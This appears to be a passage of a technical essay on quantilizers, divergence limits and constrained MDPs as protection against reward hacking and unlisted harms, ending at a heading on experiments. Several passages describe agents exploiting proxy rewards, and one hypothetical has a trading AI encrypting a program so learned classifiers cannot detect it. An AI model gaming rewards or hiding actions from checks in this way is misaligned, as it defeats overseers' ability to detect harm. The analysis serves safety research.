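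This is only a partial answer, since it still doesn't allow the AI to quantilize every trade. Carey's robust reward problem, which *When to use quantilization* also sets out, allows for a restricted family of hidden rewards, as Taylor's question requires. But Carey's restrictions apply to a single decision and do not address how harm might depend on a combination of steps.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) covers harms that depend on the whole course of events, but for an agent that imitates rather than optimises. The agent treats the entire history as the state and keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and with the remaining probability, θ, it lets the demonstrator choose. If the true model is in the set, the agent is at most 1 + θ times as likely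 as the demonstrator to take any given action.

These ratios multiply over time, but the agent asks less and less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove, without assuming that harm is additive, that any event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator. The bound is far weaker than a factor of 1/q, because it shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability. In an example with two actions and 1,000 steps, the true model starts with a weight of 0.1, and the agent drops models with less than about a thousandth of the weight. The bound is then uninformative about an event unless the demonstrator's probability of causing it is below roughly 10^−345,000.

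## Constraints that protect against some unknown costs

The ratio cap protects against every non-negative cost. But a designer often knows something about an unlisted harm, for example that it varies little between ordinary actions or depends only on a few things that sensors can measure. In such cases, a looser constraint can be enough.

To build such a constraint, the designer chooses a class of cost functions and sets a budget for each. Each budget makes one flat cut through the set of possible occupancy measures. Infinitely many cuts can leave a region with a curved boundary, such as all the policies within some statistical distance of the base policy. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) developed a training method for such regions in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*. It keeps the expected values of chosen measurements inside a convex set, which contains the straight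 line between any two of its points. The method can handle constraints such as safety budgets and closeness to an expert.

Conversely, a convex limit on departures from the base policy corresponds to a class of costs, even if the designer chose the limit for another reason. This follows from *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which shows that minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure is the same as minimising the worst expected total cost over some set of cost functions.

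### Four limits and the costs they cover

In the table, L is the ratio μ(s, a)/μ_base(s, a), and E_base and E_π are averages weighted by the base policy's and the agent's occupancies.

| Limit on departure | Costs covered | Upper bound on J(π, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap: L is at most 1/q everywhere | Any non-negative cost | J(π_base, c)/q |
| Chi-squared divergence: χ² = E_base[(L − 1)²] | Standard deviation at most σ under the base policy | J(π_base, c) + σ·√χ² |
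| KL divergence: KL = E_π[ln L] | E_base[e^(βc)] finite for some β > 0 | (KL + ln E_base[e^(βc)])/β |
| Total variation: TV = ½ · Σ \|μ − μ_base\| | Always between a and b | J(π_base, c) + (b − a)·TV |

The same bounds hold for a single decision, with action probabilities in place of occupancies. They also hold for costs that depend on the full history, with history probabilities in place of occupancies.

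To prove the chi-squared bound, let m be the base policy's expected cost. The average of L − 1 under the base policy is zero, so subtracting m from c changes nothing:

J(π, c) − J(π_base, c) = E_base[(L − 1)·(c − m)]

≤ √E_base[(L − 1)²] · √E_base[(c − m)²] ≤ √χ² · σ.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It becomes an equality when c − m is proportional to L − 1, which means the state-action pairs with the highest cost are the ones whose frequency the agent has raised most.

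The KL bound holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

β·J(π, c) − KL = E_π[ln(e^(βc)/L)] ≤ ln E_π[e^(βc)/L] ≤ ln E_base[e^(βc)].

The designer can use whichever β gives the lowest bound. Total variation is the amount of occupancy that the agent moves from some pairs to others. Moving all of it from pairs with the lowest cost, a, to pairs with the highest cost, b, raises the expected cost by (b − a)·TV.

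An agent that obeys the ratio cap also has a χ² of at most 1/q − 1, a KL divergence of at most ln(1/q) and a total variation of at most 1 − q, so it has all four guarantees. With q = 0.2, these limits are 4, 1.61 and 0.8. The ratio cap's own bound may not be the tightest for mild costs. If a cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the ratio cap's bound is 50 and the χ² bound is 12.

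### Rare and enormous costs

The order changes when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose people take a certain action once in a million choices. That action has a cost of 1,000,000 and all others have a cost of zero, so the expected cost of a human choice is 1. The table shows how much harm an agent could do if each limit were applied alone.

| Limit | Highest probability of the action | Highest expected cost |
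|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 5 | 0.000005 | 5 |
| χ² of 4 | 0.002 | 2,001 |
| KL of 1.61 | 0.147 | 147,000 |
| Total variation of 0.8 | 0.800001 | 800,001 |

These results are all consistent with the earlier bounds. For example, the cost's standard deviation under the base distribution is about 1,000, so the chi-squared bound is 1 + 2 · 1,000. The chi-squared limit is useful only if the designer has reason to believe the standard deviation is small.

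The KL limit depends only weakly on how rare the action is. If people took it only once in a trillion choices, the KL limit would still let the agent take it 6.7% of the time. This is because raising an event's probability from ε to p adds roughly p·ln(1/ε) to the KL divergence, which grows very slowly as ε shrinks. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same comparison by writing both divergences as averages over the logarithm of L. The contribution of a large log ratio grows linearly for KL and exponentially for χ². At a pair that the agent visits 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, the averaged quantity is about 6.9 for KL and about 1,000 for χ².

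Because of this weakness, an agent can stay close in KL divergence to an imperfect imitator of people while doing things that people never do, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved.

However strict a KL limit is, it can leave the expected cost with no upper limit if costs have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme cost falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose that, under the base distribution, the chance of a cost above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. The mean is then 1.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. An agent copies the base distribution, except that with probability p it picks an action that costs more than t. Its KL divergence is at most 3p·ln t, and its expected cost is at least p·t. Under a KL limit of 0.1, the agent can reach an expected cost of 2,400 with t = 10⁶, or 1.2 billion with t = 10¹², and larger values of t raise it without limit. A χ² limit of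 0.1 would keep the expected cost below 1.8.

Replacing the limit with a penalty does not help. Suppose the stated reward overestimates the true reward by these heavy-tailed amounts, and the agent maximises the stated reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence. The stated reward rises by about p·t while the divergence rises by 3p·ln t, so for any multiple, the gain exceeds the penalty when t is large enough. If the agent chooses p = 1/√t, then as t increases, its stated reward grows without limit and its KL divergence falls towards zero. If the true reward is bounded, it stays almost the same as the base distribution's because the agent hardly ever acts differently, so the apparent improvement is all error.

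A KL limit works well when the errors have thinner tails. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their expected value can rise by at most σ·√(2·KL), which is 1.8σ for a KL divergence of 1.61. The choice between the two divergences therefore depends on a belief about extreme errors, and ordinary behaviour provides little evidence about them.

### Penalties as adversaries

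Many training methods use penalties for reasons unrelated to unlisted harm, such as encouraging exploration. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that a convex penalty on the occupancy measure is equivalent to a game against an adversary that can alter the reward function but incurs a penalty that depends on the alteration. The policy that maximises reward minus the convex penalty is also optimal for the adversary's worst-case reward. Kosoy's quantilal policy comes from a similar game, in which the adversary chooses a penalty for each state.

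Being optimal for the worst-case reward is a weak property on its own. Husain and colleagues show that, under a condition that common penalties meet, this reward has the form

r*(s, a) = V(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′,

for some function V. Multiplying by the occupancies and using the flow equations gives an expected total of (1 − γ) · Σ ν(s) · V(s), which is the same for every policy. Every policy is therefore optimal for r*. The same thing happened in the earlier two-step example, where penalties of 1 and 9 left every option with a reward of 1.

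*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives a more useful guarantee. For every altered reward in a certain set, the policy earns at least its expected stated reward minus the penalty. With a KL penalty multiplied by 1/β, an alteration that subtracts Δ(s, a) from the reward belongs to the set if the average of e^(βΔ) under the base policy is at most 1. This average is the exponential moment from the KL row of the table. An alteration in the set can lower some rewards only if it raises others, because otherwise the average would exceed 1.

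Under a KL penalty on occupancies, the adversary's worst alteration is Δ = (1/β)·ln L, where L is the ratio. Under a chi-squared penalty, it is proportional to L − 1. With β = 1 and L = 1,000, the adversary subtracts about 6.9 under the KL penalty and 999 under the chi-squared penalty.

If the penalty applies to action probabilities instead of occupancies, the condition on e^(βΔ) has to hold in each state separately, so the adversary cannot lower the reward of every action in a state. Such a penalty protects against choosing worse actions than people would in the same state, but not against harm from being in that state. This explains the counterexample by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the stated reward is wrong for every action in a bad state.

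Computing a policy against such an adversary is manageable if the transition probabilities are known. Kitamura and colleagues prove that repeatedly adjusting the policy to reduce the current worst-case cost gets close to the optimum if the process can start in any state. The problem is much harder if the adversary also chooses the transitions. Even if the list of costs is finite and the adversary chooses transitions independently for each state and action, finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

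### A stated reward that correlates with the true one

Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared limit to protect against errors in the stated reward. They assume that the stated and true rewards have a correlation ρ > 0 under the base policy. The two rewards can differ by any amount where the base policy never goes, so the agent must not go there either.

Let X be the stated reward minus its base average, divided by its standard deviation under the base policy. Let Y be the true reward on the same kind of scale. Then E_base[X·Y] = ρ. The difference X − ρY is the part of the stated reward that the true reward doesn't account for. Its average under the base policy is zero and its variance is 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ². Treating it as the cost in the chi-squared bound gives

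E_π[X] − ρ·E_π[Y] ≤ √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²,

and therefore

E_π[Y] ≥ (E_π[X] − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²)/ρ.

The left-hand side is the agent's improvement on the base policy's true reward, measured in standard deviations. The designer cannot maximise it directly, because the true reward is unknown, but can maximise the right-hand side. On the original scale, this means maximising

J(π, stated reward) − λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − ρ²),

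where σ is the stated reward's standard deviation under the base policy. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation ρ. Their result follows from splitting Y instead of X. Write Y = ρX + W, where W is uncorrelated with X and has variance 1 − ρ², and let x = E_π[X]. Then

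E_π[Y] = ρx + E_base[(L − 1)·W].

Because W is uncorrelated with X, replacing L − 1 with L − 1 − xX leaves the last term unchanged. The mean square of L − 1 − xX is χ² − x², so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[Y] ≥ ρx − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − x²).

This is the best possible bound, because some W that meets the conditions makes the two sides equal.

Suppose that stated profit and true value have a correlation of 0.8 across the ten trading plans, which have profits from 1 to 10 and equal base probabilities. The last two columns give the improvement in true value that the bounds guarantee, in standard deviations.

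| Agent | Stated profit | χ² | First bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the traders | 5.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability proportional to profit above 1 | 7.33 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Probability proportional to profit above 4 | 8.33 | 1.06 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.2 | 9.50 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the top plan | 10.00 | 9 | −0.29 | −0.28 |

A quantilizer raises the probability of every plan it keeps by the same factor, which is the right response to an arbitrary non-negative cost. Under a correlation assumption, the best guarantee comes from an agent that never picks the worst plans and whose preference for the others rises steadily with profit.

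Both bounds are positive exactly when x is greater than √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². They therefore guarantee an improvement in the same cases, but they give different sizes for it and can be highest for different policies.

In the table's second row, L − 1 is exactly proportional to X, so the square-root term disappears and the true improvement equals ρx. In a single decision, an agent can always make a small change of this kind, so any positive correlation guarantees some improvement. But over many steps, the flow equations may rule out such a change, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that an improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

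The weak point is the value of ρ. Liu, Sun and Zheng say there is no principled method for choosing it. A designer might estimate it from records of ordinary behaviour, but a rare disaster can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that, apart from an unrelated loss of 1,000,000 that occurs once in a million steps, the correlation is 0.8 and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1. The loss raises the standard deviation to about 1,000 and lowers the correlation to 0.0008. A sample of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of not including the loss, in which case the estimated correlation would be about 0.8.

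### Costs built from known features

A designer who doesn't know how harmful various things are may still know which things could be harmful. Suppose every possible cost has the form

c(s, a) = w_1·f_1(s, a) + … + w_k·f_k(s, a),

where the features f_j are known and non-negative, and the weights w_j are unknown and non-negative. For a trading agent, the features might be the amount of borrowed money, the size of each trade and the number of cancelled orders.

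The designer then needs only k budgets, one for each feature:

J(π, f_j) ≤ (1/q) · J(π_base, f_j) for j = 1, …, k.

Meeting these budgets is equivalent to meeting the 1/q bound for every cost in the class, as with the single-plan constraints on the ten trading plans, so an ordinary CMDP can enforce the bound. With five features and 10,000 state-action pairs, it needs five budgets instead of 10,000 ratio caps.

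Fewer constraints can allow more reward. Suppose that, among the ten trading plans, borrowed money is the only possible source of harm and only the most profitable plan uses it. With q = 0.5, the agent may choose that plan with probability 0.2 and the second-best plan with probability 0.8, for an expected profit of 9.2, compared with 8 for a quantilizer with the same q. But if the second-best plan does harm unrelated to borrowing, the agent causes eight times as much of that harm as the human traders do, while the quantilizer causes only twice as much. The protection therefore depends on a complete list of features. This is easier to achieve than a complete list of costs with correct weights, but it is still an assumption about what can go wrong.

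Liu, Sun and Zheng also have a version of their method for rewards built from known features. The adversary chooses the weights, subject to the correlation with the stated reward, and the designer can see from the worst weights which features the policy is most vulnerable to. To get a formula for these weights, they transform the features to be uncorrelated and equal in scale, and require non-negative weights on the transformed features. This generally differs from requiring non-negative weights on the original features, so a designer who knows only the signs of the original weights can't assume that the formula covers exactly the rewards with those signs.

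### Costs that a model can learn to recognise

If the designer cannot list the features, a neural network might find them. A commenter on Taylor's 2015 post about the conservative cost constraint proposed protecting only against cost functions that are efficient to compute and possible to learn, because no efficient general method seems to exist for satisfying the constraint for every cost function. An agent with q = 0.01 can draw a few hundred samples from the base distribution and pick at random from the best 1%, but with a much smaller q it would need too many samples and would have to search for good actions instead.

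The proposal is to train two models together. One looks for a cost function under which the agent breaks the 1/q bound, and the other is the agent, which learns to score well without letting the first model succeed. A reply describes this as betting on whether an action came from the agent or from the base distribution. For example, suppose each is equally likely. For an action a, the bettor wins c(a) if it came from the agent and loses c(a)/q if it came from the base distribution. The bettor's average profit is

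½ · (E_P[c] − (1/q) · E_D[c]),

where P and D are the agent's distribution and the base distribution. This is positive exactly when the agent breaks the bound for c. Once the bettor can no longer find a profitable c, the agent meets the bound for every cost function that the bettor is able to learn.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a similar procedure for imitation, based on work by Abbeel and Ng from 2004. One algorithm trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from every strategy found so far, and another searches for a new strategy that the classifier attributes to the expert. In practice, the methods of Laidlaw and colleagues and of Liu, Sun and Zheng also train a classifier, a network that distinguishes the agent's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate ln L. Their theorems assume the true ratio, so in large problems the methods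 protect only against departures that the network detects.

Some harms are outside any learnable class. Suppose the second computer in Taylor's trading example decrypts the file before running it, and the AI encrypts its program with fresh random numbers each time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient classifier without the key can tell the AI's trades from coin tosses. The AI would pass every test that the bettor could learn and still run the program. The bettor also learns from samples, so it may never see a harm that the agent causes once in a million runs. The whole-history cap covers both cases without requiring anyone to recognise the harm.

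### Mixing demonstrations that are known to be safe

A designer can sometimes infer a class of costs from several demonstrations instead of choosing one. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider drivers who take different routes and have different preferences but all obey the same unknown rules. They model each rule as a CMDP budget, and each driver's policy stays within every budget.

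Any mixture of these policies is also safe. Let μ_1 to μ_k be the demonstrators' occupancies, and let λ_1 to λ_k be non-negative weights that add up to one. If a policy has the occupancy Σ λ_i·μ_i, then for any additive cost c with budget d,

J(π, c) = Σ λ_i · J(π_i, c) ≤ Σ λ_i · d = d.

The designer doesn't need to know c, d or how many rules there are. The guarantee is also absolute, whereas the ratio cap can allow 1/q times the harm. Lindner and colleagues show that the set of all such mixtures is equivalent to the budgets of a CMDP, so standard methods can search it. Without further assumptions, it is the largest set that is certain to be safe, because any policy outside it breaks some possible rule that all the demonstrators obey.

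Inferring a reward function from the demonstrations would not be a safe substitute. Any reward function that makes a randomised policy optimal also makes some deterministic policy optimal, as with the warehouse robot's crossing penalty, and that deterministic policy may exceed a budget.

#### Why a mixture needs coarser features

For a fixed additive reward r, a mixture of full occupancies has reward Σ λ_i · J(π_i, r). This is a weighted average of the demonstrators' rewards, so the agent could do at least as well by copying the demonstrator with the highest reward.

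To do better, the agent has to match something less detailed than occupancies. Lindner and colleagues let the designer describe behaviour by a few features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and assume that the unknown costs depend only on these. A policy is then safe if its expected features equal those of some mixture of the demonstrations, even if it visits places that no demonstrator visited. In their driving example, the agent can use demonstrations of left and right turns to learn to go straight. This gain depends on the feature list being complete, as before. If the designer also knows that every feature can only add to the cost, any policy whose expected features are all at or below those of some mixture is also safe.

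The agent may need many demonstrations to avoid losing reward. As demonstrations accumulate, it eventually loses none if the demonstrators are optimal for varied reward functions that, like the agent's own, depend only on the features. But the number of demonstrations that the theorem shows to be sufficient grows with the number of corners of the true safe set. With ten features and five rules, there may be about 3,000 corners, and roughly 700,000 demonstrations are then sufficient for a 95% chance of losing no reward. With fewer demonstrations, the agent is still safe but may be overcautious. The designer also has to estimate each demonstrator's features from recorded runs, which introduces a small error into the safety guarantee.

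The guarantee covers only additive costs. Suppose one demonstrator takes a sleeping pill and drinks nothing, and another drinks whisky without taking a pill. If the state does not record the pill, a policy can match the average of their occupancies by tossing a separate coin for each choice. It then combines the pill with the whisky a quarter of the time, which neither demonstrator does. An agent that picks one demonstrator at the start and copies that person throughout avoids the combination.

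Picking a demonstrator in this way also satisfies the whole-history cap. If the base policy chooses one of k demonstrators at random and follows that person to the end, any history is at most k times as likely under a single demonstrator as under the base policy. An agent that always copies the best demonstrator therefore satisfies the cap with q = 1/k.

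## How much performance the wider protection costs

A CMDP agent with loose enough budgets can earn at least as much reward as any agent under the ratio cap. To see why, suppose that each listed cost has a budget of at least 1/q times its base level:

d_i ≥ J(π_base, c_i)/q for i = 1, …, m.

The ratio cap keeps every non-negative cost within 1/q times its base level, including the listed ones. Any policy π that obeys the cap therefore also meets the budgets:

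J(π, c_i) ≤ J(π_base, c_i)/q ≤ d_i.

The CMDP agent can choose any policy that the cap permits, and usually many that it forbids, so

best reward in the CMDP ≥ best reward under the ratio cap.

The difference is the price of protection against every unlisted cost.

In the earlier choice among actions A to D, the utilities are 1, 2, 4 and 10 and the base probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The base distribution's expected listed cost is 0.5, so with q = 0.2 the proof requires a budget of at least 2.5. No action has a listed cost above 1, so a CMDP agent with that budget always takes D and gets a utility of 10. The quantilizer's expected utility is 5.5, which is 4.5 lower.

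A budget of 2.5 is larger than the inequality requires. The expected cost of an agent under the cap is at most the average cost over the costliest fraction q of the base distribution. In the example that average is 1, so any budget of 1 or more is enough.

With a tighter budget, the inequality can fail. For a budget d between 0 and 1, the CMDP agent takes D with probability d and A otherwise, which earns 1 + 9d. This is less than the quantilizer's 5.5 for every budget below 0.5. At d = 0.3, for example, the CMDP agent earns 3.7. The quantilizer earns more in these cases only because it ignores the budget and always takes an action with a listed cost of 1. A fair comparison of rewards has to hold both agents to the same budgets.

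### The price for a single decision

If the budgets don't restrict the agent, a CMDP agent facing one choice takes the action with the highest utility. The price of the ratio cap is then

max U − (mean utility of the best fraction q of the base distribution).

The mean in brackets is an upper-tail conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the best outcomes instead of the worst. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) defines the lower-tail version using an adversary that multiplies probabilities by at most 1/α to make the expected return as low as possible. This is the same kind of adversary as in the earlier limit from the worst runs. A quantilizer solves the same problem with the sign reversed, choosing weights of at most 1/q to make expected utility as high as possible.

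At α = 1, the adversary cannot change anything, and the CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α falls to zero, the CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome. The corresponding extremes for a quantilizer are imitating people and choosing the best action that people ever take.

Chow and colleagues use another formula for CVaR that is convenient for calculation. Applied to utility, it is

min over w of [w + (1/q) · E_D[amount by which U exceeds w]],

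where D is the base distribution. The best w is the quantilizer's cutoff. With q = 0.2, the cutoff in the four-action example is C's utility of 4. Only D exceeds it, by 6, so the formula gives 4 + 0.05 · 6/0.2 = 5.5.

A quantilizer loses no utility when people already choose the best action with a probability of at least q, because the top q fraction then contains only that action. It loses a lot when the best action is both rare and much better than the rest. If people never take the best action, no value of q removes the loss. Suppose a fifth action had a utility of 100, no listed cost and a base probability of zero. A CMDP agent would always take it, while a quantilizer could never get a utility above 10.

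### How the price changes with q

The table shows the quantilizer's results in the four-action example. Only D has an unlisted cost, which is 20.

| q | Expected utility | Price compared with always taking D | Unlisted cost, as a multiple of the base level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

At q = 0.05, the quantilizer always takes D, as a maximiser would, so it loses no performance. The bound still holds, but it now permits up to 20 times the base distribution's harm.

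Returns diminish as the designer loosens the cap by raising 1/q. Each unit added to 1/q raises utility by 1.2 between 1 and 2, by 0.7 between 2 and 5, and by 0.3 between 5 and 20. Returns also diminish in any MDP with occupancy caps, because an equal mix of the best policies for two values of 1/q obeys the cap halfway between them. The best reward under that halfway cap is therefore at least the average of the best rewards under the other two caps.

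### Adding a budget to the caps

A designer who wants both guarantees can add the listed budgets to the occupancy caps. The problem is still a CMDP, and its solution keeps each listed cost within its budget and every other additive cost within 1/q times its base level.

In the four-action example with q = 0.2 and a budget of 0.8, the agent earns 4.9. Adding the budget to the quantilizer costs it 0.6 in utility. Adding the caps to the CMDP costs 3.3, which is the price of protection against unlisted harm at this budget. The price depends on how strict the budget is:

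| Budget | CMDP utility | Utility with caps as well | Price of the caps | Unlisted cost without caps | Unlisted cost with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 16 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 5 |

At budgets up to 0.25, the caps do not reduce performance, because the budget alone keeps D's probability within its cap. The designer can work this out without knowing about D's unlisted cost, because it depends only on the utilities, the listed costs, the base probabilities, q and the budget. If D had no listed cost, only the caps would limit its probability.

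A combined problem can lack a solution only if some budget is below the base policy's expected cost. With q = 0.8, for example, the agent may take A with probability at most 0.625, so it can't meet a budget below 0.375 for the listed cost.

### Many steps

In an MDP, an agent under occupancy caps can get at most the average reward over the best fraction q of the base policy's occupancy, ranked by reward. The warehouse robot reaches this bound. With q = 0.2, half of the best fifth of the base occupancy has a reward of 1 and half has a reward of 0, so the bound is 0.5, which is also the robot's best reward under the caps.

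Other agents fall short of the ceiling because the flow equations rule out the occupancies that would reach it. In the earlier example with two rooms behind one door, the ceiling was 3.25, but the best possible reward under the caps was 3, since no agent could enter the good room without risking the empty one. An unrestricted agent faces the same risk. It always goes through the door and earns 5 on average, so the caps reduce the average reward by 2. The single-decision formula would have given a loss of 10 − 3.25 = 6.75. To find the loss for an MDP, the designer should solve the problem with and without the caps and compare the rewards.

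The ceiling for the whole-history cap is the upper-tail CVaR of the base policy's total reward. Chow and colleagues describe how to calculate a CVaR step by step, tracking both the state and the current CVaR level. When the calculation multiplies the probability of a next state by a weight, it multiplies the level there by the same weight.

Godbout and Durand examine why this method can fail when a designer uses it to search for a risk-averse policy. If a policy depends on the level, its calculated value can be higher than its true CVaR, so the search may miss the best policy. They also give an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is best at every starting level. The problem does not affect the ceiling, because the base policy is fixed and does not depend on the level.

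#### How the price grows with the length of a task

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The whole-history cap, which gives the widest protection, greatly reduces performance in long tasks because a single factor of 1/q must cover the whole task.

Suppose an agent plays T independent rounds, and in each round the utilities of the base policy's choices follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average of the top tenth of a normal distribution is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so an agent that quantilizes each round separately with q = 0.1 gains 1.755σT over the base policy.

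Under the whole-history cap, the best agent quantilizes the total over all T rounds instead. Good and bad rounds partly cancel, so the total's standard deviation is only σ√T and the gain is 1.755σ√T. The table compares these agents over 100 rounds, along with one that receives a new allowance every ten rounds.

| Agent | Total gain | Gain per round | Highest multiple for a harm that depends on all 100 rounds |
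|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizes the whole task | 17.55σ | 0.18σ | 10 |
| Quantilizes each block of ten rounds | 55.5σ | 0.56σ | 10^10 |
| Quantilizes each round | 175.5σ | 1.755σ | 10^100 |

All three agents keep additive costs within ten times the base level. For non-additive costs, the agent that quantilizes each round guarantees only the bound in the last column, as Taylor's two games showed on a small scale. The agent with ten-round blocks also keeps the tenfold bound for harms that build up within one block.

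Chow and colleagues make the same distinction for an adversary that changes the transition probabilities. If a single allowance covers the whole course of events, "the worst cannot happen at each time", but it can if the adversary has a separate allowance at every step. Similarly, an agent that quantilizes each round can get good outcomes every time, since it can choose from the best tenth in each round.

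Loosening the whole-history cap does not easily close the gap. To gain 175.5σ over 100 rounds, the agent would need a q of about 10^−68, and the resulting multiple of 10^68 gives no protection in practice. This multiple is smaller than the 10^100 in the table because quantilizing the total is the most efficient way to use a given ratio.

### Choosing q

Demski and Garrabrant's method of dividing the base error by the largest acceptable error sets q by the harm alone. A designer who can measure harm and utility on the same scale can weigh one against the other. If the demonstrators' expected hidden loss is at most k and there are no hidden benefits, Carey's result guarantees a performance of

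E_Q[U] − k/q.

A small increase in 1/q raises the worst hidden loss by k times that increase. By the cutoff formula, it raises expected utility by that increase times the base distribution's average excess over the cutoff. The designer should therefore keep lowering q as long as that average excess is greater than k.

At q = 1, the cutoff is the lowest utility of any action that people take. Imitation therefore gives the best guarantee exactly when

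k ≥ E_D[U] − min U.

For the four actions, the right-hand side is 2.2 − 1 = 1.2. If k is above 1.2, the agent should copy people. For k between 0.7 and 1.2, q = 0.5 is best, and for k between 0.3 and 0.7, q = 0.2 is best. The unlisted cost in the example has a base level of 1, so q = 0.5 is best, with a guarantee of 3.4 − 2 = 1.4. An agent that always took D would have a true performance of 10 − 20 = −10.

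Imitation is also the better choice when the stated utility is nearly the same for every action, since the agent has little to gain by departing from what people do. Quantilizing helps most when some fairly common actions are much better than average. A very small q rarely gives the best guarantee, because k/q grows faster than the mean of the top fraction as q shrinks, as long as the base distribution's mean is finite.

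Hidden benefits make a cautious choice more attractive. If an action can be better than its stated utility by up to c, the same rule applies with k + c in place of k. For the ten trading plans with k = 0.5, the best q rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when c rises from 0 to 2.

Sometimes even the best quantilizer's guarantee is below zero. With k = 3 in the four-action example, imitation has the highest guarantee of the quantilizers, but it is only 2.2 − 3 = −0.8. If the agent also has the option of doing nothing, with a value of zero, it should choose that instead.

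The best q also depends on the length of the task. Suppose the base policy's expected hidden loss is 0.01σ per round, and harm may depend on the whole course of events. The total hidden loss grows with T, while the gain from quantilizing grows only with √T. The best q is about 0.03 for one round, 0.18 for 100 rounds and 0.82 for 10,000 rounds. The guaranteed improvement on imitation is about 10σ for both 100 and 10,000 rounds, so beyond a certain length, a longer task doesn't increase it. If the designer is sure that all harm is additive, q can stay at 0.03, and the guaranteed improvement over 100 rounds is about 195σ.

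### The cost of selection

A quantilizer also requires computing power. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers building one from a language model trained on human text. The model generates many descriptions of how a good person would do a task, and the agent keeps the best one.

This procedure stays within the ratio cap because an agent that draws N samples can return an action only if the action is among them, and the chance of that is at most N times the action's base probability. The procedure earns somewhat less than a true quantilizer with q = 1/N. With five draws from the ten trading plans, the expected profit is 8.79, compared with 9.5 for the quantilizer with q = 0.2.

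The benefit grows slowly compared with the computation required. Sampling from the top 1% amounts to about 6.6 bits of selection and takes about 100 samples, and each further bit doubles the number of samples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a larger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive. It also argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. As q shrinks, the model may produce the chosen answer by simulating a biologist far more capable than any living one, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

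One commenter replies that quantilizers should be compared with optimisers, and that they are meant to be the safer of the two when the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. On this view, the statistical trade-off matters less than whether the base distribution is safe. The commenter also suggests training a second model on the filtered answers to avoid the repeated sampling.

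MIRI mentions Taylor's proposal to ease the trade-off with *targeted-impact* quantilization, which requires the agent to have a low impact only in some restricted domain. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, this seems to lead to the same sampling rule, and it is unclear where the improvement comes from. The budgets on known features described earlier show how narrower protection can raise reward.

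#### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximiser?

A more fundamental objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximiser whose choice can contain only about log₂(1/q) bits of information, so if limiting an AI's output is not enough to make it safe, quantilizing isn't either.

If a maximiser picks the best strategy it can describe in n bits, and the base distribution favours short descriptions, that strategy has a base probability of roughly 2^−n, so a quantilizer with q close to that value does at least as well. Conversely, a pseudo-random generator can produce a long list of samples from the base distribution, and about one in 2^n of them is in the top 2^−n fraction of the distribution. A maximiser can therefore match the quantilizer by giving the position of one of these samples in the list, which takes about n bits.

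The equivalence concerns the agents' scores, and agents with equal scores can cause different amounts of harm. A maximiser limited to seven bits can choose any strategy with a short enough description, including one that people never follow. A quantilizer with q = 1/128 and a base distribution of human behaviour can't choose that strategy, and its expected cost is at most 128 times the human level for every non-negative cost function. The first half of the argument fails for this base distribution because a strategy with a short description can be one that no person would follow.

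The second half describes a safer kind of limited maximiser, one that uses its few bits to choose among fresh samples of trusted behaviour. A ratio cap applies to that agent for the same reason it applies to the best-of-N procedure. The objection is also right that a very small q allows a great deal of selection. With 30 bits, the bound on expected cost is about a billion times the base distribution's expected cost, so the bound is useful only if that base cost is extremely small.

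## Experiments on protection against unlisted costs

The bounds in the earlier sections hold for agents that satisfy their limits exactly. Trained neural networks do so only approximately, so experiments have to measure how much of the protection remains. These experiments usually train an agent on a stated reward that leaves something out, then score it on a true reward that was not used in training.

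### Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations

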